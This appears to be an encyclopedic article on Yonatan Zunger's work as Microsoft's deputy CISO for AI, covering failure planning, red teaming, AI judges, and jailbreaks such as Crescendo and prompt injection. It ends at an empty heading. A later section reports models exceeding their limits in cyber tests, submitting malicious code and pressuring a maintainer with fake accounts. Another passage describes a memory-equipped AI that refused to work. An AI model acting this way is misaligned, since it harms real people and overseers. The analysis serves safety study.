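# Yonatan Zunger as Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI

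## What the job covers and where it sits in Microsoft

Yonatan Zunger is Microsoft's corporate vice president for AI safety and security and its deputy chief information security officer (CISO) for AI. A CISO is the executive responsible for an organization's security, who in practice decides which risks to deal with first, makes sure somebody deals with them, and reports progress to the board. Microsoft's CISO is Igor Tsyganskiy. In IT Brew's *Microsoft focused on cybersecurity brings in 13 new deputy CISOs* (2024), the global CISO describes the post as covering the overall cyber defence of Microsoft, its products and its business operations. A deputy CISO is responsible for one area of that defence.

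Zunger is responsible for AI, and he defines his area broadly. Most public information about the job comes from Microsoft's own pages and from podcasts that its employees host, so it is a better guide to how the company describes the work than to how well the work is going.

### Why Microsoft has deputy CISOs

In May and June 2023, a Chinese hacking group called Storm-0558 apparently got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people and 22 organizations on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The victims included senior US officials, GeekWire (2024) reported. That November, Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), a company-wide security programme. Mackie (2024), in *Microsoft Broadens Secure Software Development Initiative*, described it as the successor to Trustworthy Computing, which began in 2002. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a Russian state-sponsored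 group, Midnight Blizzard, had got into its internal systems and its executives' email.

In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported on the Exchange attack. It found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*).

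SFI began five months before that report, so SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push* is wrong to describe it as a response. Microsoft greatly expanded the programme after the report. In May 2024, the company promised in *Security above all else* to put security ahead of every other product feature, tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security milestones, and announced deputy CISOs who would oversee SFI together with the engineering teams.

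By September there were 13 deputies. According to Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), they and Tsyganskiy form the Cybersecurity Governance Council, which is responsible for the company's overall cyber risk, defence and compliance. Some deputies cover product lines, such as Gaming, Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud platform, while Identity, Government, Threat Landscape and AI cut across products. The council works out SFI's priorities with engineering leaders and reports on risk to the CISO, who reports to the senior leadership and the board. Microsoft later added deputies for European regulation, internal operations, and partners and suppliers.

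Sources disagree about whom the deputies report to. According to Microsoft's progress report, some report to the engineering division whose security they are responsible for, while others oversee a "foundational security function" and report to the CISO. GeekWire wrote that all 13 report to the CISO's office. Microsoft's report is the better authority, but it doesn't specify which of the 13 areas belong to which group. SecurityWeek counted AI among the engineering divisions, which is odd for a job that covers every division's AI. The reporting line matters because an executive who vets products is in a weaker position if he reports to the people who build them.

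The hierarchy above the deputies has since changed. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense* reported that Tsyganskiy had promoted two executives to "Operating CISO", reporting directly to him. It mentioned no change to the AI post. *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Hayete Gallot took over Microsoft Security from Charlie Bell in February 2026, with both reporting to the chief executive, Satya Nadella.

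### How Zunger came to the post

Zunger was using both titles by 7 August 2024, when he introduced himself with them on *Navigating AI Safety and Security Challenges with Yonatan Zunger* (2024), an episode of Microsoft's BlueHat Podcast. His exact start date as deputy CISO is not public. Igor Sakhnov, the deputy CISO for identity, dates his own appointment to April 2024, so Zunger's probably falls between that spring and August. The vice presidency may well be the older title, because the hosts of the Practical 365 Podcast introduced him with that one alone in an undated episode. He still had both titles in June 2026, according to the author note on the technology publisher InformIT's *Phillip Misner* page.

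He began as a theoretical physicist working on string theory, then left academia for Google in its early years. There he worked on core search and ranking, then ran the high-capacity search team and what he calls planet-scale storage. He turned toward safety in 2011, when Google made him chief technology officer of its social products just before it launched its social network, Google+. In *Microsoft's Yonatan Zunger on Red Teaming Generative AI* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, he said it took him about three weeks to see that the hard problems in that job were security, privacy, abuse and harassment rather than technical ones.

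Google called all this "privacy". The EU was then drafting its data protection law, the GDPR, and people were paying attention to privacy, so the word became a euphemism for anything that could go wrong. Zunger says the privacy team he helped build was really a team for fixing all the problems. He later co-led privacy for the whole company. After Google, he spent a few years at the startup Humu, where his duties included compliance and legal, according to Microsoft's *Yonatan Zunger posts*, and then two years at Twitter. Microsoft hired him as chief technology officer for identity and network access, the systems that establish who a user is and what that user may reach. Within months, he says, the company "dragooned" him into generative AI, which produces text and images.

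Zunger now argues that safety work should have no internal divisions, and he had already run a department that worked this way, though under a misleading name. He can therefore argue from experience, but he also came to the job with his mind made up.

### Two titles, six pillars

Zunger's two titles carry different duties. As deputy CISO, he sits on a council concerned with cyber risk, defence and compliance. As vice president, according to the company biography that GeekWire printed, he is responsible for "ensuring Microsoft's AI products are safe and secure". A chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent without a security breach, so that kind of harm fits his duties as vice president more easily than the council's work.

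In an interview Microsoft published in early 2025, Zunger called his group "a very horizontal team" and divided its work into six pillars: AI research, infrastructure, empowerment, evaluation and review, incident response, and policy and engagement. He didn't define each pillar in the interview, but he explained most of what they involve on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast.

Research is for weaknesses the team finds that nobody knows how to fix. Researchers and engineers work with the product team to devise a remedy, ideally one that other systems can reuse. Infrastructure means shared software that makes it easy for product teams to do things safely. Ease matters because developers tend to work around security requirements that slow them down, as Microsoft wrote in its SFI progress report. Empowerment is mostly teaching. It covers the training, tools and documentation for work that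 software can't do on a team's behalf, such as analysing a product's risks or writing a good incident response plan.

For evaluation and review, Zunger says his people test and vet every piece of generative AI software before Microsoft ships it. The AI Red Team, whose members attack systems to find failures that standard tests miss, takes on the riskiest and most novel software. For incident response, the group brings AI expertise to emergencies and helps coordinate the company's reaction. Policy and engagement, he says, involves talking and listening to interested parties outside Microsoft, around the world.

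The six share a mission statement, which is to give stakeholders "justified confidence in the safety of Microsoft's AI products". Zunger says the word "justified" matters a lot. Marketing can produce confidence, but customers and regulators need grounds they can inspect for their confidence to be justified. Microsoft can't meet that standard merely by reporting that it has a team.

If AI is involved and "someone or something can get hurt", the matter belongs to Zunger's team. This applies whether or not there was an attacker, whether or not the victim was a customer, and whether the damage was to data, money or a person's body.

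### The case against separate teams

In the 2025 interview, Zunger said the biggest misconception in the field is that security, privacy and safety are three distinct things. He called boundaries like these "a factory of nasty incidents", because a security team can decide that a problem sounds like privacy while the privacy team decides that it sounds like security, and nobody fixes it.

On The BlueHat Podcast, Zunger also argued that computer science does itself serious harm by treating product engineering, the study of how a system will work, and safety engineering, the study of how it will fail, as separate fields. His model is civil engineering, whose practitioners he describes as safety engineers who occasionally build bridges. On this view, it is too late to bring in a safety specialist once the design is finished.

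Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the AI Red Team, told Susanna Ray of Microsoft's news site much the same thing, calling security, responsible AI and AI safety "different facets of the same coin". ("Responsible AI" is Microsoft's name for its policies and reviews on harms beyond security breaches.) But he is a close colleague of Zunger's, so his agreement shouldn't count as independent support. Zunger also named no actual incident that fell between two teams when he told his story. The mechanism is easy to believe, and anyone who has worked in a large organization has probably seen it happen, but the story doesn't show how often it causes AI failures compared with haste or plain error.

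Companies also have a sensible reason to draw these lines, since privacy has its own law, security has its own adversaries, and people get good at one or the other by doing it for years. Zunger's argument works much better against boundaries that let a team turn a problem away than against specialization itself. His own group, with its six pillars and dedicated red team, is full of specialists.

### What the wide scope costs

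Zunger's team is responsible for every way AI can hurt someone, and he sorts problems by harm to keep it from spending its time on trivial ones. The team at first listed jailbreaks, prompts that get a system to ignore its restrictions, as a threat. It took them off the list after finding that, by his estimate, 99% of the examples amounted to someone making a chatbot speak in a funny voice. He argues that a jailbreak is a technique and deserves attention only when it gets an adversary something worth having.

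Sorting by harm shortens the list, but the remaining items still require a wide range of knowledge. The same team has to think about stolen models, racist manifestos and anthrax. Zunger says he lacks both the expertise and the security clearances to deal with weapons alone, and when a system produces something worrying in that area, the team phones governments to ask how bad it is. There is also a lot to review. In 2024 Microsoft had more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers, who together ran 5 million software builds a month. Only some of that work involved AI, though the share has surely grown. A central group can vet everything at that scale only if most of the vetting is light.

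Accountability is the more serious problem. Suppose that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, shows one person's private conversation to another. According to biographies GeekWire published in 2024, Kumar Srinivasamurthy was the deputy CISO for consumer products, including Copilot, and his duties covered privacy for Microsoft's AI services. Terrell Cox, deputy CISO for security products, also oversaw privacy compliance as vice president of privacy engineering. Zunger was responsible for making AI products safe and secure. Each of the three could reasonably have claimed the problem, but each could also have passed it to another, like the teams in Zunger's own story. The governance pages of the SFI progress report contain no rule for which deputy takes the lead when their areas overlap.

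On a generous reading, the scope rule provides the missing way to decide who owns a disputed problem. If no AI harm is ever out of scope for Zunger's team, the team can't turn a problem away as someone else's, so every problem has an owner of last resort. This seems to me the best argument for such a broad remit, better than the claim that the three fields are really one.

However, having an owner of last resort tempts everyone else to leave problems to that owner, so a lot depends on what product teams must do themselves. On paper, their duties begin well before Zunger's review. Engineering teams must follow the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), Microsoft's rules for building secure software, which require them to model threats, test security and keep a rehearsed incident response plan. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) also places responsible AI leads and accountable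 vice presidents inside the product groups. The teams' duties continue after the review. The red team reports its findings to the product team, as any penetration tester would, and the product team works on the fixes with whatever help it needs. When a product depends on keeping its system prompt (the developers' standing instructions to the model) secret, Zunger's people tell the developers that this can't be done reliably and offer to help with a redesign, though changing the product remains up to the developers.

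The incentives behind this division of labour favour security over other AI risks. SFI made security a core priority in every employee's performance review and linked senior leaders' pay to progress on security plans, so a product group has strong reasons to listen when Zunger calls as deputy CISO about a breach. He may also call about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice while working exactly as its developers built it, but a group that ignored him then would not obviously miss any security milestone.

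## How Zunger says to plan for AI failures

Zunger's basic rule for planning is to work out what might go wrong with a system and have a plan for each of those things. He thinks the rule applies to anything from cloud software to a school field trip. An engineer also needs a procedure for finding possible failures and choosing what to do about them, and Zunger described his at length on The BlueHat Podcast in August 2024.

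He said then that he wished his team had already published a book on the subject. InformIT now sells one, *Building Safer Technology* (2027), which is almost certainly by Zunger and five co-authors. The store's page about the six of them doesn't give a title, but the book's examples include bank loans, social media comments and a criminal sentencing algorithm, all of which Zunger has used himself. The book is 320 pages long and was on sale by November 2026, despite its copyright date.

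### From a list of failures to a plan

Zunger says a team should start listing failures on the day somebody has the idea for the product, and should go through the system three times. On the first pass, the team asks what happens if each component makes an error or receives bad input, whether by accident or from someone malicious. On the second, it starts with attackers and asks what they want and how they would get it. Zunger counts anyone who uses the system for a purpose its designers didn't intend as an attacker. On the third, the team starts with the people the system affects and looks for circumstances in their lives that could make a failure worse for them than for others.

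The first pass alone would look much like failure mode and effects analysis, an established technique for listing the ways each part can fail. According to 2016 lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the things this technique misses include unsafe interactions, combinations of failures and possibly the human operators. Zunger's other two passes fill some of these gaps because they start from people. His example is software that recommended criminal sentences. Its makers left out race, he says, but they used income and neighbourhood, which are good proxies for race in most of the US. They wanted to predict who would commit another crime, but they could only measure who was charged with one. The tool could therefore recommend harsher sentences for black defendants without any component breaking.

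Next, the team traces each failure as a sequence of events. Somebody could intervene at each event, and when the team compares the sequences, it often finds a few interventions that help against many failures. The best intervention is a design change that makes the failure impossible. Such changes are easy early on and close to impossible once the system exists. Zunger has seen projects two weeks from launch return to the design stage for six months because someone pointed out a basic problem.

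Some failures will get through anyway, so the team also decides how it will notice them and what it will do. Zunger's example is abuse on a social network. A user who sees a vicious comment gets upset within about two seconds and takes minutes to calm down, and seeing the comment again makes the distress worse. The network's operators would like a detailed report, but a long form keeps the comment in front of the user. Zunger would give the user a button that gets rid of the comment within five seconds and have the operators look for patterns of abuse separately.

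Finally, the team asks whether it has the resources to handle the failures that remain. If the system needs human help too often, the team changes the design again.

### Nine principles and five errors

In May 2025, Zunger, in *How to deploy AI safely*, set out nine principles. In shortened form, they are:

1. Understand what might go wrong, and have a plan for each thing.
2. Analyse the whole system, including the people in it, for every type of failure.
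3. Keep doing this from the first idea until the system shuts down.
4. Write a safety plan that explains what the system is for, what the risks are and what you will do about each.
5. Reason about an AI component by imagining a room full of well-intentioned but inexperienced new hires in its place.
6. Expect to spend more time testing, and less time coding, than with traditional software.
7. Back up written criteria for decisions with test cases on which several people agree.
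8. Monitor decisions and cross-check a sample of them.
9. Present information carefully whenever it passes to a person or between teams.

The first four are general safety engineering. The written plan matters most to anyone who approves systems, because Zunger tells reviewers to read it. He says they should ask whether it covers everything that might go wrong, including surprises, and whether the remedies make sense.

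Zunger gave a slightly different list of nine principles in *Security and Agentic AI* (2025), an episode of the podcast Afternoon Cyber Tea hosted by his Microsoft colleague Ann Johnson. He included watching for five common errors and left out presenting information carefully. The episode came out on 3 June, but in it he speaks of the blog post as still to come, so the podcast list is probably the earlier version.

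The five errors can occur in any analysis, recommendation or decision, whether a person or an AI system makes it:

- **Garbage in, garbage out:** the input is bad, so the output is bad too.
- **Misinterpreted data:** the input means something different from what the analysis assumes.
- **Hallucination:** the output contains information that the source data doesn't support.
- **Omission:** the output leaves out a caveat or some context that changes the meaning.
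- **Unexpected preferences:** the output gives priority to factors other than the ones its owners wanted.

The sentencing software made the second error when it treated a criminal charge as a crime. Zunger considers error intrinsic to AI and advises against using AI for any job that needs the right answer every time.

### A safety plan for a bank-loan tool

Zunger works through the example of a hypothetical AI tool that helps a bank's loan officers. The tool is supposed to receive an applicant's average period of continuous employment over the past five years, but it instead receives the average length of each job.

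Suppose a consultant has worked without a break for five years on ten six-month contracts. The tool should receive a figure of 60 months but receives six, so a steadily employed person looks like someone who can't keep a job. This hurts the consultant only if the data supplier sends the average per job, the bank's software passes it on under an ambiguous label, the model recommends a refusal, and the loan officer agrees. The bank could step in at any of these points.

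The short example plan below is for a tool that summarizes loan applications and recommends a decision to a loan officer, who makes the final decision. Entries marked "Zunger" come from his post, and the others are illustrations.

| What can go wrong | Change to the system | How the bank notices and responds |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misreads the employment figure (Zunger) | Define the data precisely where it enters the tool (Zunger); show the officer the full job history | Recheck a random sample of decisions (Zunger); reopen wrongly refused applications |
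| An applicant hides instructions to the model in a payslip | Show the officer the full job history; give the tool no power to approve loans | Compare payslips with employers' records; suspend affected loans |
| The summary omits a guarantor | Show the officer the original application | Let applicants correct the summary and appeal |
| The tool misjudges a very large loan | Send large loans to more experienced staff (Zunger) | Review the tool's other large recommendations |
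| Something happens that nobody listed | Keep a way to process loans by hand | Name a person who can switch the tool off |

The officer's view of the job history is a good candidate to build first because it helps against both the misread figure and the doctored payslip. Refusals need a separate check. The bank learns about a bad approval when the borrower defaults, but it may never learn that it wrongly refused a consultant, who goes elsewhere.

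The example also suggests that Zunger was right to include the ninth principle in the final list. Following the advice to define information precisely when it passes between teams would have prevented this case, whereas a warning about misinterpreted data only alerts engineers to the problem.

### The objection to likelihood times impact

Risk managers commonly give each risk a likelihood and a severity, multiply the two, and deal with the largest products first. Zunger calls this a terrible approach for engineers. He thinks it suits insurers, who need to manage the total risk across a large portfolio. Engineers have to deal with each particular failure, and he thinks the product is misleading for both common and rare ones.

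On a large service, an event that sounds rare can be routine. Zunger quotes a former colleague who said that if something happened to one in a million people once a year, at Google it happened six times a day. Six a day is 2,190 a year, which implies about 2.2 billion users. A company with that many users can assume the failure will happen, and has to pay to deal with it every day.

Zunger says that when a failure is both really rare and disastrous, multiplying its tiny probability by its huge cost gives statistical noise, "not a medium number". Suppose a failure would cost a bank $1 billion, and nobody knows whether its yearly chance is one in ten thousand or one in ten million. The expected loss is then between $100 and $100,000 a year, a range too wide for the bank to set a sensible budget. Either figure could also make the failure look minor beside everyday fraud. Zunger therefore tells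 teams to assume each failure will happen and ask what their plan is.

But a team with a limited budget still has to decide which plan to pay for first. The MIT notes criticize failure mode analysis because it treats important and unimportant failures alike and can fill thousands of pages of worksheets. A team that followed Zunger's rule literally could have the same problem. Zunger himself doesn't follow it literally. He sends high-impact decisions to more experienced people and saves his red team for the riskiest products, and the book has a section called "Choosing Priorities". Even his final question, whether the team can afford the remaining failures, depends on how often each one happens and what it costs to handle. This is still a calculation of likelihood times impact, though the data are much better when the failure is common.

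The US standards body, NIST, hasn't given the idea up either. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and NIST advises organizations to treat the highest risks most urgently. The composite needn't be probability multiplied by magnitude, so an organization can follow NIST and still give extra weight to disasters. Zunger's objection is strongest against using a low score as a reason to have no plan. AI Safety Book's *Safety engineering* supports him on this point, since it calls for any competent risk management to consider improbable, high-impact events. Once every serious failure has at least a basic plan, ranking is a reasonable way to divide the rest of the money.

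### New hires and a second model

Zunger repeats the fifth principle most often. He wants people to picture an AI system as a new hire fresh out of school, eager and intelligent but "occasionally dumb as a rock". In a short video for Microsoft, he uses an intern instead. On Afternoon Cyber Tea, he said the biggest risk in AI is that people think of it as "the computer" and expect perfect answers, which the comparison is meant to counter. Managers already know how to get reliable work out of unreliable people. They have a second person review important decisions and choose when someone experienced should check the work, without supervising every step.

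Zunger also uses AI to check AI. In 2024 he described a customer service chatbot that answers questions from a company's website. The model first decides whether it should answer the question; it rejects a request for a pancake recipe, for example. It then writes search queries, ordinary software runs them, and the model summarizes the results and drafts an answer. Finally, the system prompts a model to act as an editor, which must add a footnote linking each statement to a source page and delete any statement it can't support.

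Zunger said the editor doesn't need a long rulebook, because models learn from human writing what an editor or a compliance officer is like. One of the podcast's hosts asked how he knew the compliance officer wouldn't act like a television villain. Zunger called this exactly the right question and said the answer was testing.

Zunger claimed that the editing step eliminates fabrications. That is too strong given his later view that error is intrinsic to AI, because the editor is also an AI component. The editing step is also aimed mainly at one of his five errors. An editor that deletes unsupported statements will keep a false one if the website is wrong, and it can't restore a caveat that the draft left out. A loan tool could cite the consultant's six months correctly and still recommend a refusal.

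The comparison to a room full of new hires may overstate how well such checks work. Different people tend to make different mistakes, so a second person often catches what the first one missed. But two copies of the same model may well miss the same errors, and a hidden instruction that misleads the model writing the text can also mislead the one editing it. A different model, or a person who sees the original documents, gives a more independent check.

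### Is AI still like a new hire?

By late 2026, the comparison no longer described AI's abilities well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how much coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, were speeding up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. But success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

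These are one company's estimates for its own work, but they vary so much between tasks that the agents are hard to describe with a single level of seniority. A manager who has seen a new hire do one job well can usually predict how the next will go, but that prediction could be badly wrong for these agents, so a team should use measured results on each task to decide how much checking it needs. The team should also keep measuring, as the third principle requires, because the results changed a great deal in seven months. Zunger's basic advice to expect mistakes holds up, since the agents still failed at more than half of the tasks in both groups.

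The word "well-intentioned" is a bigger problem. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

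*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. This gives some support to a possible defence of the analogy, that the model was trying to do its assigned task and had misunderstood the limits. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attacked more often than two of its predecessors, in tests where every action was simulated and the model's cyber safeguards were off.

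This shows that a model can exceed its limits without being tricked, and even when it can describe the harm that would result. It doesn't prove malice, and the conditions were more permissive than a bank's would be. Zunger's five errors don't cover such behavior well, because they concern faulty analysis. "Unexpected preferences" comes closest, if it includes a preference for finishing the task over staying within limits.

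Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has since offered a more cautious comparison. In October 2026 he argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop it mid-task, as The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). His view differs less from Zunger's than it seems to, because Zunger had already warned that AI "can be deceived", and that the more an AI agent can do, the more an adversary can accomplish by confusing it. Banks don't rely on the good character of new hires either. Nadella's comparison is still safer to plan with, because controls on insiders have to work whether or not the insider means well.

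Most of Zunger's method doesn't depend on the assumption of good intent. A design that makes a failure impossible still works without it, and so do limits on what the tool can access. If the loan tool can't release money, its motives matter much less. Logs that the model can't alter and a rehearsed response also remain useful. So does human approval for large loans, provided that the person approving a loan looks at the original documents as well as the model's account of them.

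Other safeguards get weaker. A second model might accept the same bad excuse as the first, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. Following Zunger's advice to give AI systems more autonomy as they earn trust also becomes riskier, because a system's good behaviour while it can only make suggestions is limited evidence of what it will do once it can act. Bad behaviour in a test still deserves to be taken seriously, even if the model seems to have treated the test as a simulation.

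The simplest fix is to extend Zunger's second pass, in which a team lists possible attackers. The team can add the model itself to the list and ask what the model could do with the access they are about to give it.

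## How Microsoft tests and reviews its AI products

Testing shows where a safety plan is wrong about how a system will fail. Zunger said on The BlueHat Podcast that generative AI software is really easy to build and really hard to test. A developer can quickly write something that works in the one or two cases they think of, then find that it behaves quite differently on real input.

### From review to release

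Microsoft's descriptions of its process fit together roughly as follows. The product team works out what could go wrong and designs against it, then measures how often the system fails in ways Microsoft already knows how to test. If the system is high-risk or very novel, the AI Red Team also attacks it and sends the product team a report. After the fixes, the product goes through what Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* calls "a central pre-release oversight process" to verify that the team has dealt with the risks. After release, Zunger's group helps coordinate the response to any AI incident.

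Measurement is useful for failures that Microsoft already knows about. If a product mustn't give a certain kind of answer, software can send the product many questions that invite that answer and count the bad replies. Red teaming is for failures that nobody has learned to measure yet. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Zunger described it as opening up the system, throwing in a bunch of raccoons and seeing what happens.

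Early experiments with giving AI systems a lasting memory produced failures that few people would have thought to measure. A small quirk would lead a system to conclude that humans were out to get it. The system stored that conclusion and reinforced it by reading it back, until it could no longer drop the idea. In another failure, the AI would refuse to work. Zunger says the developers then improved that kind of memory. When the red team discovers a new attack technique, it often adds the technique to PyRIT, its free testing software, so that others can check their own systems for the same weakness.

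Zunger's group can vet every AI product only if most of the vetting is light. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the red team carried out just over 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, or fewer than two a month. At that rate, the team can have attacked only some of the AI products Microsoft released, so for many of them vetting probably consists of measurement and a review.

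### An AI judge and a human check

Zunger explained on The BlueHat Podcast that Microsoft's testing frameworks run in a loop. Testers write a set of cases and decide what should happen in each. They run the cases through the product and give the outputs to another AI system, which grades them against a written rubric. People then check the overall results and read the outliers.

For the bank-loan tool, one case could be the consultant with ten six-month contracts. The judge would use a rubric to check whether the summary reports 60 months of continuous employment, and a person would read any summary that failed. Zunger wants colleagues and AI systems to help write the cases, because real users are "infinitely weirder" than anything one developer can imagine.

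Human reviewers also check the judge, because Zunger says a rubric is as hard to tune as the product. If five of 100 outputs are harmful, a judge that passes all 100 is right 95 times, so testers need to count separately how many of the five it caught.

A rubric is a kind of written policy, and Zunger knows from his experience with social media that such policies are hard to write. One way to check a policy is to send the same items to several reviewers and see whether they agree, and Zunger says they usually don't.

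But reviewers can agree perfectly while applying a terrible rule. Zunger's favourite example is a Facebook rule against calls for violence based on protected characteristics such as race. When a post combined two characteristics, the rule applied only if *all* of them were protected, though Zunger thinks Facebook meant *any*. Facebook's training material therefore treated a call to kill black children as permitted, because being a child wasn't a protected characteristic. Zunger calls this basically a typo, but ProPublica, which published the material in 2017, presented it as a deliberate policy on subsets of protected groups.

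Zunger's remedy is for policy writers to list examples that should and shouldn't break the rule, including hard ones, and to check them every time they change the rule. Engineers can do the same for an AI judge, and they should rerun the examples when they switch to a new model version.

Even a good test set will miss rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million uses, a team needs about three million tests. A failure that rare can still happen routinely on a large service, so the team has to keep looking for it after release.

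### Rating dangerous know-how

AI judges are weakest in specialist subjects. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that they work well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Microsoft needs human experts for those, and its severity scale for dangerous know-how helps it decide when to call them. Zunger described the scale on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast:

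| Severity | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses to help |
| 1 and 2 | Gives information that anyone could find on the internet |
| 3 | Gives an answer that might help with a hard step |
| 4 | Gives the right answer for a hard step |

Zunger didn't explain the difference between severity 1 and severity 2, which is an internal detail. The "hard steps" are the parts of a dangerous project that people who know only the basics can't get past, and they often don't look hard to outsiders. A tester may recognize that an answer concerns a hard step without knowing whether the answer is correct, so Zunger's team phones governments when an answer reaches severity 3.

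The scale is a sensible way to decide which answers need an expert, but it grades each answer against what is already public. An assistant that gathered scattered public facts into a workable plan could save somebody a lot of effort without any single answer scoring above 2. Zunger didn't say how Microsoft scores a whole conversation, and some of the best-known attacks on AI systems take place over many turns.

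### Jailbreaks and built-in weaknesses

One of these is Crescendo, discovered by Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The attacker starts with a harmless question and asks for a little more each time. In Zunger's example, the system eventually wrote a long racist manifesto, although each request seemed reasonable after the one before.

Zunger realized that the same questions would have worked on a person. Social psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. He concluded that jailbreaks are a machine version of social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing what an attacker wants. This is partly why his team lists jailbreaks as techniques rather than threats. The red team's study likewise records the jailbreak as a technique and the resulting harm as an impact.

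That is a sensible way to keep track of failures, but a technique can still deserve its own defences. Making a model harder to jailbreak helps against many failures at once, because an attacker may use the same trick to get a manifesto or instructions for a weapon.

In November 2024, Zunger said that he and Russinovich would soon publish a paper on why such attacks are inevitable. This was almost certainly *The Price of Intelligence*, which they wrote with Ahmed Salem and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin. It argues that hallucination, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks are weaknesses inherent in current language models, and probably in language models of any kind. An indirect prompt injection is text in an email or document that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions.

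Each weakness comes from something that makes the models useful. A model produces likely text and has no separate way to check whether it is true. It takes in instructions and data as one stream of language, so it can mistake one for the other. It also responds to context and persuasion much as people do, because it learned from what people wrote. The paper recommends using several layers of defence and building every system on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail. The summary in Communications of the ACM calls the problem "significant but surmountable", which here means engineers can manage it even if they can't remove it.

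The case is strongest for prompt injection. The Economist, in *Large Language Models and how to stop AI's 'lethal trifecta'*, also calls LLMs' inability to separate code from data an inherent security problem. The security expert Bruce Schneier is more hopeful in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). He expects that a researcher will someday work out how to separate the two, but advises caution until then. The comparison with social engineering is weaker support, because it might be possible to make a machine immune to manipulation even though nobody can make people immune. The disagreement changes little for a team that has to release a product this year.

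### What the red team learned from 100 products

Zunger and Russinovich co-wrote the January 2025 study by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which has 26 authors. The study draws on the red team's work on more than 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications. It describes each attack in terms of the system, the person the testers are imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The testers imitate attackers and also ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when nobody was trying to produce it.

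The main practical lesson is to start from possible real-world harms and work backwards. The same model is much riskier when it summarizes patients' records than when it helps with creative writing. The team also found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated mathematical ones, or better. In one case, a model that could read images usually refused illegal requests in typed text but often complied when testers put the request in a picture. In another, a video-processing application used an outdated component, unrelated to AI, that could have let an attacker reach internal systems.

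Some of the work was closer to social science. The team gave an image generator prompts that mentioned people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating their gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and labelled the results by hand. It also tested how chatbots respond to people who are grieving or thinking about harming themselves, and was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the company had policies by September 2026 for managing risks in "sensitive human-AI interactions". The red team's work may have contributed to them.

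"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" says that the work of securing AI will never be complete, and that the realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. It recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models.

The study presents lessons from experience, so it can't show how safe Microsoft's products are. The authors chose five cases to describe and don't report how many weaknesses the team found, how serious they were or how many the product teams fixed. The operations also ended in October 2024, before AI agents could do most of what they can do now.

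### Who can stop a release

Microsoft's AI Red Team is very probably part of Zunger's organization. The host of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast told him that "you have AI Red Team under you", and he answered her question without correcting her. He called it "our AI Red Team" on the other podcast, and evaluation is one of his group's six pillars. It is not public whether the team's leader, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, reports directly to Zunger.

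The Office of Responsible AI seems to work with Zunger's group but sit outside it. Microsoft has a separate chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the red team works closely with the office to define categories of harmful content, in line with the company's Responsible AI Standard. This suggests that the office leads policy on these harms, while Zunger's group tests whether products cause them. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* that Microsoft has since reorganized the standard around models, platform services and applications.

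It is less clear who can block a release. The phrase "central pre-release oversight process" implies that somebody can, but doesn't identify who. Microsoft is more specific about its most capable models. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, gives the final decision on deploying them to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Zunger has never publicly claimed a veto. He didn't say whether the projects he saw sent back to the design stage were Microsoft's, or who made the decision. A count of the releases that reviewers had delayed or refused would be much better evidence that the process can stop a product.

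### Models from other companies

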